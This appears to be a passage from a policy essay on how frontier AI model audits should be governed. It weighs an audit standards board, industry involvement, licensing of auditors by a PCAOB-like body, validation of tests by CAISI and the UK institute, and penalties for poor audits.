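| Industry groups | None over outsiders | The best knowledge of the models | Fast | Weak |

Manheim and colleagues propose an audit standards board that would issue guidance that changes with the technology, much as the US board for accounting standards answers questions about new kinds of transaction. They prefer broad principles, supported by some rules, because a company can satisfy a narrow rule while missing its purpose. For example, a principle of openness about training would still apply after developers invented a new training method, whereas a rule about one method might not.

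Manheim and colleagues think industry-led standards lack credibility. They call the Frontier Model Forum, which leading developers founded, a laudable attempt to create standards, but one that could leave the industry in control of them. Yet they leave the funding and structure of the board they propose to a coalition that would include developers, and they leave open whether the board would accredit auditors. Developers need to take part because they know things about their models that nobody else does, but they should not have enough votes to block a standard.

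The Under Secretary would have the most power of any candidate, but perhaps not enough staff to use it. The bill creates the position in one line of its definitions. Within 180 days of enactment, the office would have to write rules for frameworks and for licensing IVOs, among other duties. The bill would let the office charge developers a registration fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registration. An office with so little money would struggle to judge every applicant's biological and hacking tests.

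CAISI and the UK institute should probably validate the tests, while a body like the PCAOB licenses, inspects and assigns the auditors. Both institutes have experience of testing, and if each kept its own secret questions, one leak would not spoil both sets. Separating the two roles would also help when a test fails, because a body that had both approved the test and licensed the auditors who used it would have a reason to defend it.

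Elected lawmakers, or a regulator that answers to them, should decide how much risk to accept, because biology experts have no special authority to decide what danger the public should bear. Freedman hopes that independent verifiers could "insulate the facts" from such political choices. Scholl calls that fanciful, pointing out that the evidence for vaccines has not protected them from politics. He is probably right that no arrangement can keep politics out. But if the validators published their evidence before lawmakers chose a limit, outsiders could at least see when somebody had changed the facts to suit the choice.

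Removing bad auditors may be difficult whoever has the power to do it. According to Scholl, governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because the market would become even more concentrated. If only three firms could assess frontier models, barring one would leave the other two with all its clients, and officials might decide to tolerate poor work instead. The licensing body therefore needs smaller penalties it can use early. It could ban the person who led a bad audit, stop the firm from taking new clients, or make it pay another team to repeat the work.
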